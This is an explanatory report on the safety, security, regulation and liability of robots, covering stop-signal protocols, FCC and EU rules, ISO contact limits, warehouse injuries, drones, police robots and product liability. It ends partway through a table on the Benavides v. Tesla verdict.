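Many factory machines exchange stop signals through industrial safety protocols. These protocols number each message so that the receiver can detect missing or repeated ones. A timeout detects late messages, and a checksum, a number calculated from the contents, detects garbled ones. Engineers designed these checks to catch accidents such as radio interference, but people sometimes mistake them for protection against attack.

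Suppose a handset sends the warehouse robot three numbers: 12 for the robot, 57 for the counter and 1 for "keep running". The checksum is their sum, 70. If interference changes the 12 to 14, the numbers add up to 72, so the robot rejects the message. But an attacker who wants the robot to keep running after someone has pressed the stop button can send 12, 58 and 1 with a checksum of 71. The robot accepts this because the sum is correct. Real protocols use more complicated formulas, but these are public, so an attacker can do the same calculation.

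A *message authentication code* is calculated from the message and a secret key, so only a device with the key can calculate the right code. If the code is 64 bits long, an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would typically need hundreds of millions of years to forge one message.

Authentication alone does not stop an attacker from recording a genuine "keep running" message and sending it again later. A counter in each message lets the receiver detect the repeat, provided the authentication code also covers the counter.

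A delay that grows gradually is harder to detect. If the handset sends ten messages a second and an attacker holds each one a millisecond longer than the last, the robot receives a message about every 101 milliseconds, well within its half-second timeout. After five minutes, the messages arrive three seconds late, so the robot would travel an extra 4.5 metres before responding to the stop button. To prevent this, the robot can keep sending the handset new random numbers and stop unless an authenticated reply to each one arrives within half a second.

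The stop channel needs both an authentication code and the safety protocol's own checks, including its checksum. The authentication code also detects garbled messages, but if the radio module checks the code, a fault can still garble the message on its way to the safety controller. The safety protocol's checks cover that last step, and engineers can calculate how often they would miss an error.

Authentication can block genuine messages if the robot's key has expired. If the robot runs until it receives an authenticated "stop", an expired key or a jammer could leave it running. If it needs a steady supply of authenticated "keep running" messages, as with the passive stop described earlier, either problem makes it stop. This design still lets an attacker halt the robot by jamming the signal. In a warehouse that mostly wastes time, but a drone or humanoid needs a stop response that is safe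 whenever it is triggered.

### A stop that works on a compromised robot

Laflamme warned that an attacker in control of a G1 could disable its collision detection and other safety checks. If the stop signal passes through a computer the attacker controls, the attacker can block it, even if the signal is authenticated. In the Siemens test cell, software on the G1's own computer carried out the last part of the stop, so an attacker who took over that computer could prevent both the light curtain and the emergency stop button from stopping the robot.

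The warehouse robot can avoid this with a separate safety controller that receives the stop signal directly, holds its own key and cuts power to the motors. The main computer may send movement commands, but it must not be able to read that key, change the controller's software or switch the controller off. To test this, a reviewer can have the maker load software on the main computer that commands full speed and ignores every stop signal, then press the stop button in an empty aisle. The robot should still stop. If it travels farther than usual because the main computer no longer helps it brake, the separation distance has to allow for the extra travel.

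A humanoid is harder to protect because it relies on its walking software to keep its balance as it stops. If an attacker controls that software, an independent circuit can only cut the power and let the robot fall. That may be better than letting the attacker walk it into someone, but only if nobody is close enough for it to fall on them.

### Should a robot's country of origin decide?

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get it. The Department of War (the Pentagon) can exempt a robot or a class of robots.

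The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) gives two reasons for adding foreign-produced robots to an FCC list, both from a group of national security agencies. Dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security if supplies failed, and the robots' connections create a cybersecurity risk. The agencies warned that foreign actors could use the robots' data for surveillance or "remotely commandeer the robots". The FCC must add equipment to the list once it receives such a determination from the agencies.

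The listing covers only new models. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) explains that people can keep using robots they own, shops can keep selling models it has already authorised, and federal agencies can still buy foreign robots.

Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the rule covers connected ground robots weighing more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including humanoids, warehouse robots and pavement delivery robots. The rule excludes drones, most road vehicles and fixed factory robots, some of which have their own rules. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component cost, rising to 75% in 2029.

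A robot's origin matters partly because the maker can still change the robot after selling it. A reviewer can inspect today's software, but a hostile government could pressure the company that writes the next update. Inspectors may also struggle to find out what a robot contains. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that supports restrictions, points out that manufacturers need not disclose the origin of every component, and that the disclosure gap is wider for software. The new rule is similarly weak because it relies on manufacturers to certify that their robots are not on the list.

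Critics object that the rule treats allies and rivals alike. Project DISCO, a technology trade group's policy site, estimates that the FCC's recent origin-based restrictions, which include the robot listing, will cost about $4.4 billion over five years. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), commenting on a similar ban on foreign routers, prefers the FCC's earlier approach of naming specific suppliers, as it did with the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, because it considers that more targeted. Naming suppliers causes less disruption, but a new supplier can stay off the list until officials notice it.

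The bigger problem is that the content test is a poor measure of security. For example, an American factory could build a robot from $5,000 worth of parts, including a $400 foreign computer that runs foreign software. Because the computer is only 8% of the cost, the robot can count as domestic even if the whole fleet shares one password. A new German robot with signed updates and an independent stop would need an exemption, while an older foreign model with a known flaw can stay on sale.

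The exemption process also has an economic aim. Manufacturers must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Sidley adds that they must state how many people they will hire and how much factory space they will add. In an August poll of 14 robotics companies, reported in Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026), six considered the listing beneficial, six considered it harmful, and two expected no effect. Their opinions largely corresponded to where they made their products.

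The listing nearly stopped existing robots from getting security patches, because FCC rules bar changes to listed equipment, even if the FCC authorised the model earlier. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, allows software updates until at least 1 January 2029, but many robots bought in 2026 may still be in use after that. When a robot's maker is foreign, there is good reason to examine who controls its updates and where its data goes, but robots from every country should have to pass the tests in the attack map.

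### The Cyber Resilience Act and the UN vehicle rules

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected products wherever they are made. It entered into force in December 2024. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027 (European Union, *Article 71 Entry into force and application*, 2024). The reporting duties also cover products already on the market, according to Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026).

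Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that a malicious actor is exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
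| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

A manufacturer that keeps poor logs may never learn of an attack, so the deadlines might never start. A researcher's private warning would not normally start them either, unless someone was already exploiting the flaw. Even if the reporting rules had applied in 2025, Unitree's silence that summer might not have broken them.

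The duties that begin in December 2027 should help more with such cases. Manufacturers will have to design security into their products and deal with vulnerabilities throughout the support period, normally at least five years. Some products will also need an outside assessment, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. The EU's Machinery Regulation will separately require protection against tampering that could make a machine dangerous.

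Cars have their own rules, UN Regulations No. 155 on cybersecurity and No. 156 on software updates. Both entered into force in January 2021. The EU applied them to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. The United States does not apply them, so robotaxis in California do not need approval under them.

Regulation No. 155 requires a manufacturer to manage cyber risks from a vehicle's design until after production ends. An authority audits the company's procedures and issues a certificate for up to three years. The manufacturer must also show that it has assessed and tested each vehicle type. It must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

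Under Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer must protect updates from tampering, record which software each vehicle type uses and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or reach a safe state.

Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the UN regulations give manufacturers a fixed number of days to repair a flaw. A town council could set its own limit in the grocery robot's permit. For example, if a flaw let outsiders take control of the robots, the permit could require the operator to keep them in the depot until it had installed and tested the repair.

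## What do workers and people in public places have to bear?

A robot with no security flaws can still wear people out or get in their way while working as its maker intended. A warehouse worker may have to keep up with a robot for a ten-hour shift, and a family may hear drones delivering to other households all afternoon. The warehouse robot's safety case does not cover such burdens, because it addresses only whether the robot stops in time.

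### Sharing a workspace with a robot

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) lists four ways for people to work close to an industrial robot. With a *monitored stop*, the robot stops when someone enters its space and stays still until they leave. With *hand guiding*, a worker moves the arm by holding it. *Speed and separation monitoring* lets the person and the robot move at the same time, and the robot slows down or stops to keep a set distance. *Power and force limiting* allows the robot to touch someone but limits how hard.

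The rules for all four methods are in ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 one, which named the four methods but gave no details. The new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". An arm that can safely hand someone a sponge becomes dangerous when it holds a knife, so a buyer cannot rely on a label that describes only the arm.

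The 2025 edition makes the separation distance formula binding. The contact limits are in an annex that is formally not binding, but the main text refers to them, and the company that installs the robot must measure the forces and pressures of a collision. The United States has adopted the revision as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. ANSI, the American standards body, calls it the country's most significant robot safety revision in over a decade.

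### How hard may a robot hit someone?

The limits aim to keep any accidental contact below the onset of pain, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. They come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, confirm that the 2025 standard keeps them unchanged. The limits allow an impact lasting less than half a second to be at least twice as hard as sustained pressure. For a hand, the limit is 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 newtons after that.

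The table uses the force limits listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The last column shows the top speed these limits would allow for an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms.

| Part of the body | Sustained force | Brief impact | Top speed of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 newtons | Needs its own risk assessment | Depends on that assessment |
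| Abdomen | 110 newtons | 220 newtons | 0.78 metres a second |
| Chest | 140 newtons | 280 newtons | 0.63 metres a second |
| Hands and fingers | 140 newtons | 280 newtons | 1.36 metres a second |
| Thighs and knees | 220 newtons | 440 newtons | 0.66 metres a second |
| Lower legs | 130 newtons | 260 newtons | 0.36 metres a second |

The face limit of 65 newtons is about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object. The speeds come from a model that treats the body as a spring between two masses:

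*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body part)

*F* is the force limit and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. The force limit is the same for a hand and a chest, but the robot arm may hit a hand at more than twice the speed because a hand is light and the blow pushes it away.

A hand resting on a steel table cannot move away from a robot arm pressing down on it. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO's speed calculation does not explicitly cover this case, and recommend treating the trapped body part as infinitely heavy. This lowers the robot's top speed for contact with the hand from 1.36 metres a second to 0.32. A reviewer should therefore ask where the arm could trap someone, and measure the force there first.

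The area of contact matters as much as the force. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, researchers set an arm to stop at about 31 newtons. Over 4 square centimetres, that is 7.8 newtons per square centimetre, far below the face limit of 110. If the arm held a screwdriver with a 0.25-square-centimetre tip, the same force would produce 125 newtons per square centimetre, which is above the limit.

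The limits have a narrow basis. Researchers in Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The results are little help in judging how much pressure would hurt a child or a frail care-home resident. ISO 10218 also excludes service robots that interact with the public, so a shop that advertises its robot as compliant may be relying on limits that were not set for its customers.

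### Injuries from pace

Contact limits protect workers from a robot that hits or traps them, but not from back injuries when the robot delivers goods faster than a person can safely lift them.

The most detailed public figures come from Amazon's warehouses. Managers expected workers to pick and scan about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses, but as many as 400 in robotic ones, or one every 9 seconds, according to Carrier Management's (2020) summary of an investigation by the news organisation Reveal. Serious injuries were more frequent in the warehouses with robots than in those without, according to company records from 2016 to 2019 described in Wired's *Amazon's Safe New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*. In 2019, the robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, according to OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*.

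This is the most direct comparison available, but it is old and doesn't prove that the robots caused the difference. Amazon may have put robots in its busiest warehouses, where injuries would have been more common anyway. The rates also combine every kind of serious injury, so it isn't clear from them how many workers were hit by robots. Strain from the higher targets is a plausible explanation for the difference.

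The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 was nearly twice that of its warehouse peers. A Senate committee found a similar gap for all injuries over seven years, according to Michigan Public (2024). These gaps reflect Amazon's management, training and delivery promises as well as its robots.

Amazon reports that its worldwide rate of recordable injuries has fallen 43% in six years, and its rate of injuries that keep someone off work has fallen 70%. Both sides could be right, because a rate can fall by 43% and still be well above a competitor's. The rate of injuries that keep someone off work would also fall if managers gave more injured workers light duties instead of sending them home.

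The choice of comparison can hide the gap. Amazon described its rate of 6.5 injuries per 100 workers as close to the average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees. But The Nation (2024) reported that Amazon employs 79% of the people in those warehouses, so its own rate largely determines the average. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, calculated a rate of 3.8 for the other warehouses of that size. Including Amazon raises the average to about 5.9. Amazon objects that competitors report their injuries under different codes.

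Robots can also reduce injuries per item handled while increasing injuries per worker. Suppose a robotic warehouse has 7.5 injuries per 100 workers each year instead of 5, but each worker handles three times as many items. Injuries per item have halved, so the company can truthfully call the warehouse safer, even though each worker is 50% more likely to get hurt. A review on behalf of workers should use injuries per worker.

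### What robots take off people's hands

Workers benefit most clearly when a machine goes somewhere deadly in their place. Bomb disposal is the standard example. In Los Angeles County in 2016, a police robot with a claw took a gun from an armed suspect, so no officer had to approach. These machines can also create dangers. In 2011, a San Francisco police robot dropped old grenades and ran over them, though none exploded (Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*).

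Whether a warehouse worker benefits from a robot depends on how the employer uses the time saved. The worker gains if the robot lifts the 20-kilogram crates and the worker checks labels at the old pace. But if the manager quadruples the target, the worker does thousands of light lifts instead of a few heavy ones. Zanella and colleagues cite research in which working with robots that respond to people cut idle time by 85%, which would reduce ten idle minutes in an hour to a minute and a half. An employer would welcome that, but some of the idle time may have been a worker's only rest.

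### Cameras, training and a say in the decision

A robot that keeps its distance from people has to monitor them. Bricher and Müller used a depth camera and software that located individual body parts, so that a robot arm could move faster when only a less sensitive body part was near. Their system shortened a screwdriving task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, but they present the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

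The same images could show a manager how often each worker pauses. A worker who knows this may stop taking breaks, which adds to the strain. The employer could have the machine process images on board and delete them within seconds, except for recordings around a collision or near miss. A written ban on using images to discipline workers would be easier to enforce if only those recordings existed.

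Training should start with what the robot in that workplace can do. Hartmann and colleagues report that the installer must now state the contact limits, the robot's stopping distances and how many people may be in the area. A worker could then practise freeing a trapped colleague and learn why a new gripper needs new measurements. The new standard also lists 22 tasks for the risk assessment to cover, up from ten, including installation and disposal. Cleaners and repair staff may face more danger than the operator because they work in areas around the robot that are normally off limits.

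Employers should consult workers before buying a robot, while the layout and targets can still change. The EU AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but this does not oblige them to listen. A better process would be to let workers try the job for a week at the proposed pace, and then ask them which movements hurt and what they would change.

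Remote operators also work at a set pace. In the earlier example, an operator who spent three minutes on each request could handle 20 an hour. If the company cut the target to 90 seconds, the operator could support twice as many cars but would have half as long to notice a school bus's flashing lights. Attention also fades on a quiet shift, so operators need breaks and a change of task. A permit can cap each operator's requests per hour and bar the company from penalising an operator who keeps a car waiting out of caution.

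### Blocked pavements and streets

Workers have an employer, a contract and perhaps a union, but pedestrians who meet the grocery robot have no equivalent and never agreed to share the pavement with it.

The robot's operating limits allowed it on pavements as narrow as 1.5 metres. If the robot is 0.6 metres wide and stops at one edge, it leaves 0.9 metres. A wheelchair 0.7 metres wide could just pass, unless there was a lamp post on the other side. The limit is based on the room the robot needs. To leave 1.2 metres for everyone else, a council would have to restrict the robot to pavements at least 1.8 metres wide.

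A robot in its safe state can still endanger other people. If it loses its connection and stops on a kerb ramp, a wheelchair user halfway across the road may be unable to get out of the traffic. The robot should therefore treat a ramp like a road crossing and enter only when it can get clear. A blind person's cane may miss a low robot or strike it without warning, and a deaf person cannot hear a spoken request to step aside.

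Averages don't show how often robots block the same person. If 99.5% of encounters go well, a wheelchair user who meets ten robots a day is still blocked about once every 20 days. Most other pedestrians would step around the robot and not think about it again.

Blocked streets also cost a city money. During the December 2025 power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on Waymo's emergency line, and taxpayers who had never taken a robotaxi helped pay for that time. California's July 2026 rule lets emergency services clear an area, which should shorten such delays, but it does not compensate the city for the staff time.

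### Drones overhead

A delivery drone's customer accepts its noise in exchange for a parcel, but the neighbours hear it and get nothing in return. If a depot sends out 200 deliveries a day along one corridor and the drones return the same way, people living below hear 400 passes, or an average of one every 108 seconds over a 12-hour day.

People can choose a home away from a main road, but a drone delivery corridor can open over a quiet garden after they have moved in. A single drone pass may be quieter than a passing lorry, but residents cannot opt out by not ordering deliveries, and if one household persuades the company to avoid its roof, the drones fly over someone else's.

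Cameras raise a similar problem, because a drone may need one to find a clear landing spot and it also captures the garden next door. In Governing, Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project argues that American court rulings on aerial surveillance rest on outdated assumptions. Judges who allowed police to look down from aircraft decades ago were not considering a small drone that can fly up to a window, zoom in and perhaps detect heat. A delivery company has less reason than the police to watch people, but the police or an advertiser could still want its recordings. Limits on what the company stores protect neighbours better than a promise about how it will use the images.

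### What American environmental review covers

Congress first told the FAA in 2012 to bring drones into the national airspace, and the agency describes its approach as phased and incremental (FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*). Because the FAA is a federal agency, the National Environmental Policy Act requires it to consider the environmental effects of its decisions, such as approving a drone delivery service.

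The agency first checks whether the decision belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect. If so, the decision usually needs no detailed study. Otherwise, the agency prepares an environmental assessment, a fairly short report on effects such as noise and harm to wildlife. If the agency finds no significant effect, it can go ahead. If it finds one that the operator cannot sufficiently reduce, it has to prepare a full environmental impact statement and invite public comment.

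The result therefore depends on what counts as significant. For aircraft noise, the FAA has long used a yearly average of day and night sound levels, in which each night flight counts as ten. It generally treats an increase as significant only if it is at least 1.5 decibels and the average reaches 65. For flights in the daytime, the average is

average level = *L* + 10 × log₁₀(*N*) − 49.4

where *L* is the sound energy of one pass, expressed as if it all arrived in one second, and *N* is the number of passes a day. Suppose *L* is 70 decibels. The 400 daily passes then average 46.6 decibels, far below the threshold. To reach 65, the company would have to make about 27,500 passes a day, or one every 1.6 seconds for 12 hours.

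An average noise level can fairly summarize the noise around an airport, but it doesn't adequately measure a sound that interrupts a conversation every two minutes. A council or an operator could also limit how loud any single drone pass may be and how many passes are allowed per hour. Environmental review is also badly suited to questions about cameras, and it doesn't cover a pavement robot that needs only a city's permission.

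A fair consultation would put the following questions to people who live under the route, including those who will never use the service:

- At what hours would the noise disturb you most? (Night-shift workers sleep in the day.)
- After hearing a demonstration at the planned height, how many passes an hour would you accept?
- Which paths, ramps, gardens and windows should the machines avoid?
- What should the company do when a machine blocks your way, and how quickly?
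- What result would persuade you that the trial should end?

The company should give the highest planned number of flights over each street as well as the average for the town. The council must be willing to refuse the company's proposal. It should hold the consultation before it fixes the route, visit groups of disabled residents in person, and publish what it changed in response.

### Police robots

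Police can use robots against people with the authority of the state, which a delivery company does not have. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas at a barricaded suspect, then drove it on top of him when he fled. In Dallas in 2016, police killed a gunman by detonating an explosive carried by a robot, and a grand jury later found this justified. People operated both robots remotely, so a review based only on autonomy would have missed the main risk.

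The Policing Project's proposed framework for laws on police robots would have lawmakers, not individual police departments, list the permitted uses. The police would record each deployment and disclose what the robot did and what data it collected. Human operators would decide where a robot patrols and how it deals with people, but the robot could avoid obstacles by itself. An outside body would audit the police, and independent testers would check that the robots are safe near the public.

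The framework would also require police to announce in advance where they will send patrol robots and why. This could reveal whether poor neighbourhoods get robots while richer ones get officers, or whether a robot might frighten people away from a protest. An agency could keep a location secret if it documented significant reasons, so an auditor would need to check how often it used that exception.

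The hardest dispute is over force. The Policing Project supports a moratorium on robots using force, lethal or not, until there is better evidence. Officers are allowed to use force partly to protect their own lives, a reason that doesn't apply to a robot. People may also use force more readily when they see the suspect on a screen. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a ban on weaponised robots because he thought police sometimes need them to deliver less-lethal force. Distance could help, since an officer who is in no danger can wait. That supports sending the robot to talk or look, and it makes it harder to claim that force is needed immediately.

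In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors proposed letting police use robots for lethal force in some circumstances, then banned it after public opposition. The framework would also require vendors to be able to disable robots that police misuse. This would give the public another safeguard, but a company may be reluctant to disable a good customer's robot, and an attacker could exploit the remote switch.

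### China's proposed rules for humanoids

A humanoid robot in someone's home may touch them, watch them undress or act as a friend, which raises questions that a patrol robot does not. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. The text of the standard is not finished, and the public can comment until 9 December on the plan to write it.

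*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a planned Chinese standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. A humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot while it is switched on. The user would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact. A single control would turn off the robot's emotional mode, and makers could not design the robot to encourage emotional dependence. The robot would protect privacy automatically in private settings, encrypt biometric data such as faces, and delete data within a time limit. When an owner scraps the robot, its data would have to be destroyed beyond recovery.

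Each robot would also have a unique code that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible. The proposal is one of nine planned mandatory standards for humanoids, and the manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it (Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). These companies know the technology, but they also sell the features that the standard would restrict.

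China's science ministry issued separate guidelines for research and development on 30 November. They call for visible markers that identify robots as robots, and for ways to suspend or end their operation by hand. Developers of robots for children, older people and disabled people should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

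The identification rule is the easiest to check. Consent to contact is harder because a care robot that washes a resident every morning could ask once, every day or before each movement, and a resident with dementia may agree without understanding. Consent should at least lapse when the person pulls away or says stop, even if they agreed earlier.

The emotional switch has a different weakness, which is that people who have grown dependent on the robot are the least likely to press it. The ban on encouraging dependence matters more, but the drafters will have to define it in terms an inspector can measure. For example, a tester could say goodbye to the robot 100 times and count how often it pleads with the tester to stay, acts hurt or asks another question to prolong the conversation.

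### Turning burdens into permit conditions

A reviewer can address most of these burdens in a permit. The numbers in this table are examples, and a council or an employer would need to agree on the actual numbers with the people affected.

| Burden | Condition | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked pavements | Routes that leave 1.2 metres clear beside a stopped robot, and no waiting on ramps | Location logs and spot checks by wheelchair users |
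| Drone noise | Flights from 9 am to 7 pm, at most ten passes an hour over any home, and a limit on the loudest pass | Microphones under the route |
| Cameras | Deletion within 24 hours unless there is an incident, and no other use of the images | An audit of stored files |
| Pace of work | A maximum number of items an hour, agreed with workers | Scanner records and anonymous surveys of pain |
| Unresolved complaints | A telephone line that a person answers, with the number on every machine | Test calls, and repeat complaints about the same place |

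The complaints line should not require an app or an account, because the people it serves are not customers. The council should receive the complaints at the same time as the company.

Before a robot trial begins, its organizers need to choose a measure of success and record existing conditions. For half of 2023, New York City kept a 400-pound security robot in the Times Square subway station to deter crime. Critics pointed out that the station already had cameras and that people rarely saw the robot leave its charging pad. The city did not bring the robot back after the pilot. If the city had set a target beforehand, such as more calls for help answered, it could have reported whether the robot achieved anything.

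Injuries are too rare to be the only measure in a short workplace trial. At 6.5 injuries a year per 100 workers, a warehouse with 100 workers would average between one and two in three months. If the robots raised the rate by half, the average would be between two and three, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Pain surveys and records of skipped breaks and items handled per hour would reveal a problem sooner.

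The council could start the grocery robots on a few streets. If they made 2,000 trips without blocking a ramp, the true rate would probably be below 0.15%. At 500 trips a day after an expansion, that could still mean about five blocked ramps a week. Wheelchair users can judge better than the company whether that is tolerable, so the council should agree the limit with them before the first trip.

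## Who is liable when the machine does harm?

Permit conditions can make injuries rarer, but they do not provide compensation when someone is hurt. If a grocery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, someone has to pay for the treatment and lost wages, and the pedestrian may have to prove in court who that is.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

*Negligence* means failing to take reasonable care. The pedestrian has to prove that a particular person or company owed them care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. This would be easy to prove against an operator that knowingly sent out a robot with worn brakes.

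*Product liability* depends on whether a product was defective. In the European Union, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful, but the injured person normally has to prove the defect.

*Strict liability* is liability that does not depend on carelessness. EU product liability is strict but requires a defect in the product, while some laws require neither carelessness nor a defect. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a car must usually pay when the car injures someone on the road.

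Autonomy makes negligence harder to prove because nobody chose the movement that caused the injury, though many people contributed to it. Suppose a machine injures a pedestrian, and the evidence gives a 40% chance that the maker was at fault, 30% for the operator, 20% for the software supplier and 10% for the supervisor. English and American civil courts usually require proof that a defendant is more likely than not to be responsible. None of these probabilities exceeds 50%, so the pedestrian could lose against all four.

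Product liability is hard to apply to software that changes and to decisions that are hard to explain. By the time of the trial, the robot may be running a different version of the software from the one involved in the accident. It is also unclear when a single mistake amounts to a defect. A driver who carelessly overlooks a pedestrian is negligent, however good their record. If a person-detector misses one person in 100,000, its maker can argue that the detector is excellent, and may be unable to explain why it missed the person who was harmed.

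Making the operator strictly liable avoids most of these problems for the pedestrian. Companies may still dispute which of them is the operator if one owns the robot, another supervises it and a third controls its software.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that are placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old rules covered only products from before that date, so neither set of rules would have covered a robot first sold that day. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December".

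The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, so its developer can be liable as a manufacturer. A company that builds machines for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a robotaxi company that built its own cars could be liable even if it never sold one.

A maker can often defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence when the cause is software, or a missing safety update, that was within the maker's control. Under the Directive, a maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. According to the Directive's introductory notes, a maker remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A product may also be defective, according to the same notes, if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection.

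Injured people also get help with evidence. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose what it knows. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example because it lacks a log that the law requires;
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm.

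The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that they are likely. The pedestrian would not have to explain how the robot's AI works. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A maker can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence could matter a great deal for machine learning, because makers will probably argue that no known test would have revealed a rare failure. Countries may restrict the defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

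The Directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In August 2026, the law firm counted three of the 27 member states as finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany has since followed with a law that covers apps, software and AI from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Sweden's law will start on 1 January 2027 at the earliest, under the bill described in the parliamentary notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). In a country without a new law, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. For a while, a pedestrian's chances of compensation may therefore depend on the country where the robot injured them.

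The Directive mostly leaves out companies that only operate a robot and the people who supervise it, so claims against them still depend largely on national negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But that Act imposes duties and fines and gives an injured pedestrian no right to compensation.

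### Who answers for the driving in Britain and California

Someone must also be responsible when a self-driving car speeds or runs a red light without hurting anyone. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how it drives. While the car drives itself, the person at the wheel is immune from prosecution for offences such as careless driving. They must still take over when the car gives them a proper warning, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car drives badly, the authorities can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. In 2025, the government planned to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

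Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car first compensates the injured person, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. That can include an owner who failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

California has moved less of the responsibility. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees an empty car run a red light can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, because there is no driver to ticket. Manufacturers must also report traffic violations to the DMV, which can demand further information about risky behaviour, according to Covington. Because one company receives all the notices for its fleet, a repeated fault should be easier to spot than among thousands of drivers' tickets. The notices do not decide who compensates an injured person, who may still have to sue.

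### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict in this area concerned Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that could steer and control speed but required the driver to watch the road throughout.

On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car's system had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*

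The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked geofencing to keep Autopilot off that road, a camera to check that McGee was watching, and automatic braking that would respond to hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* gives the figures behind this division:

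| | Share of fault | Share of $129 million in compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | About $86 million | None |
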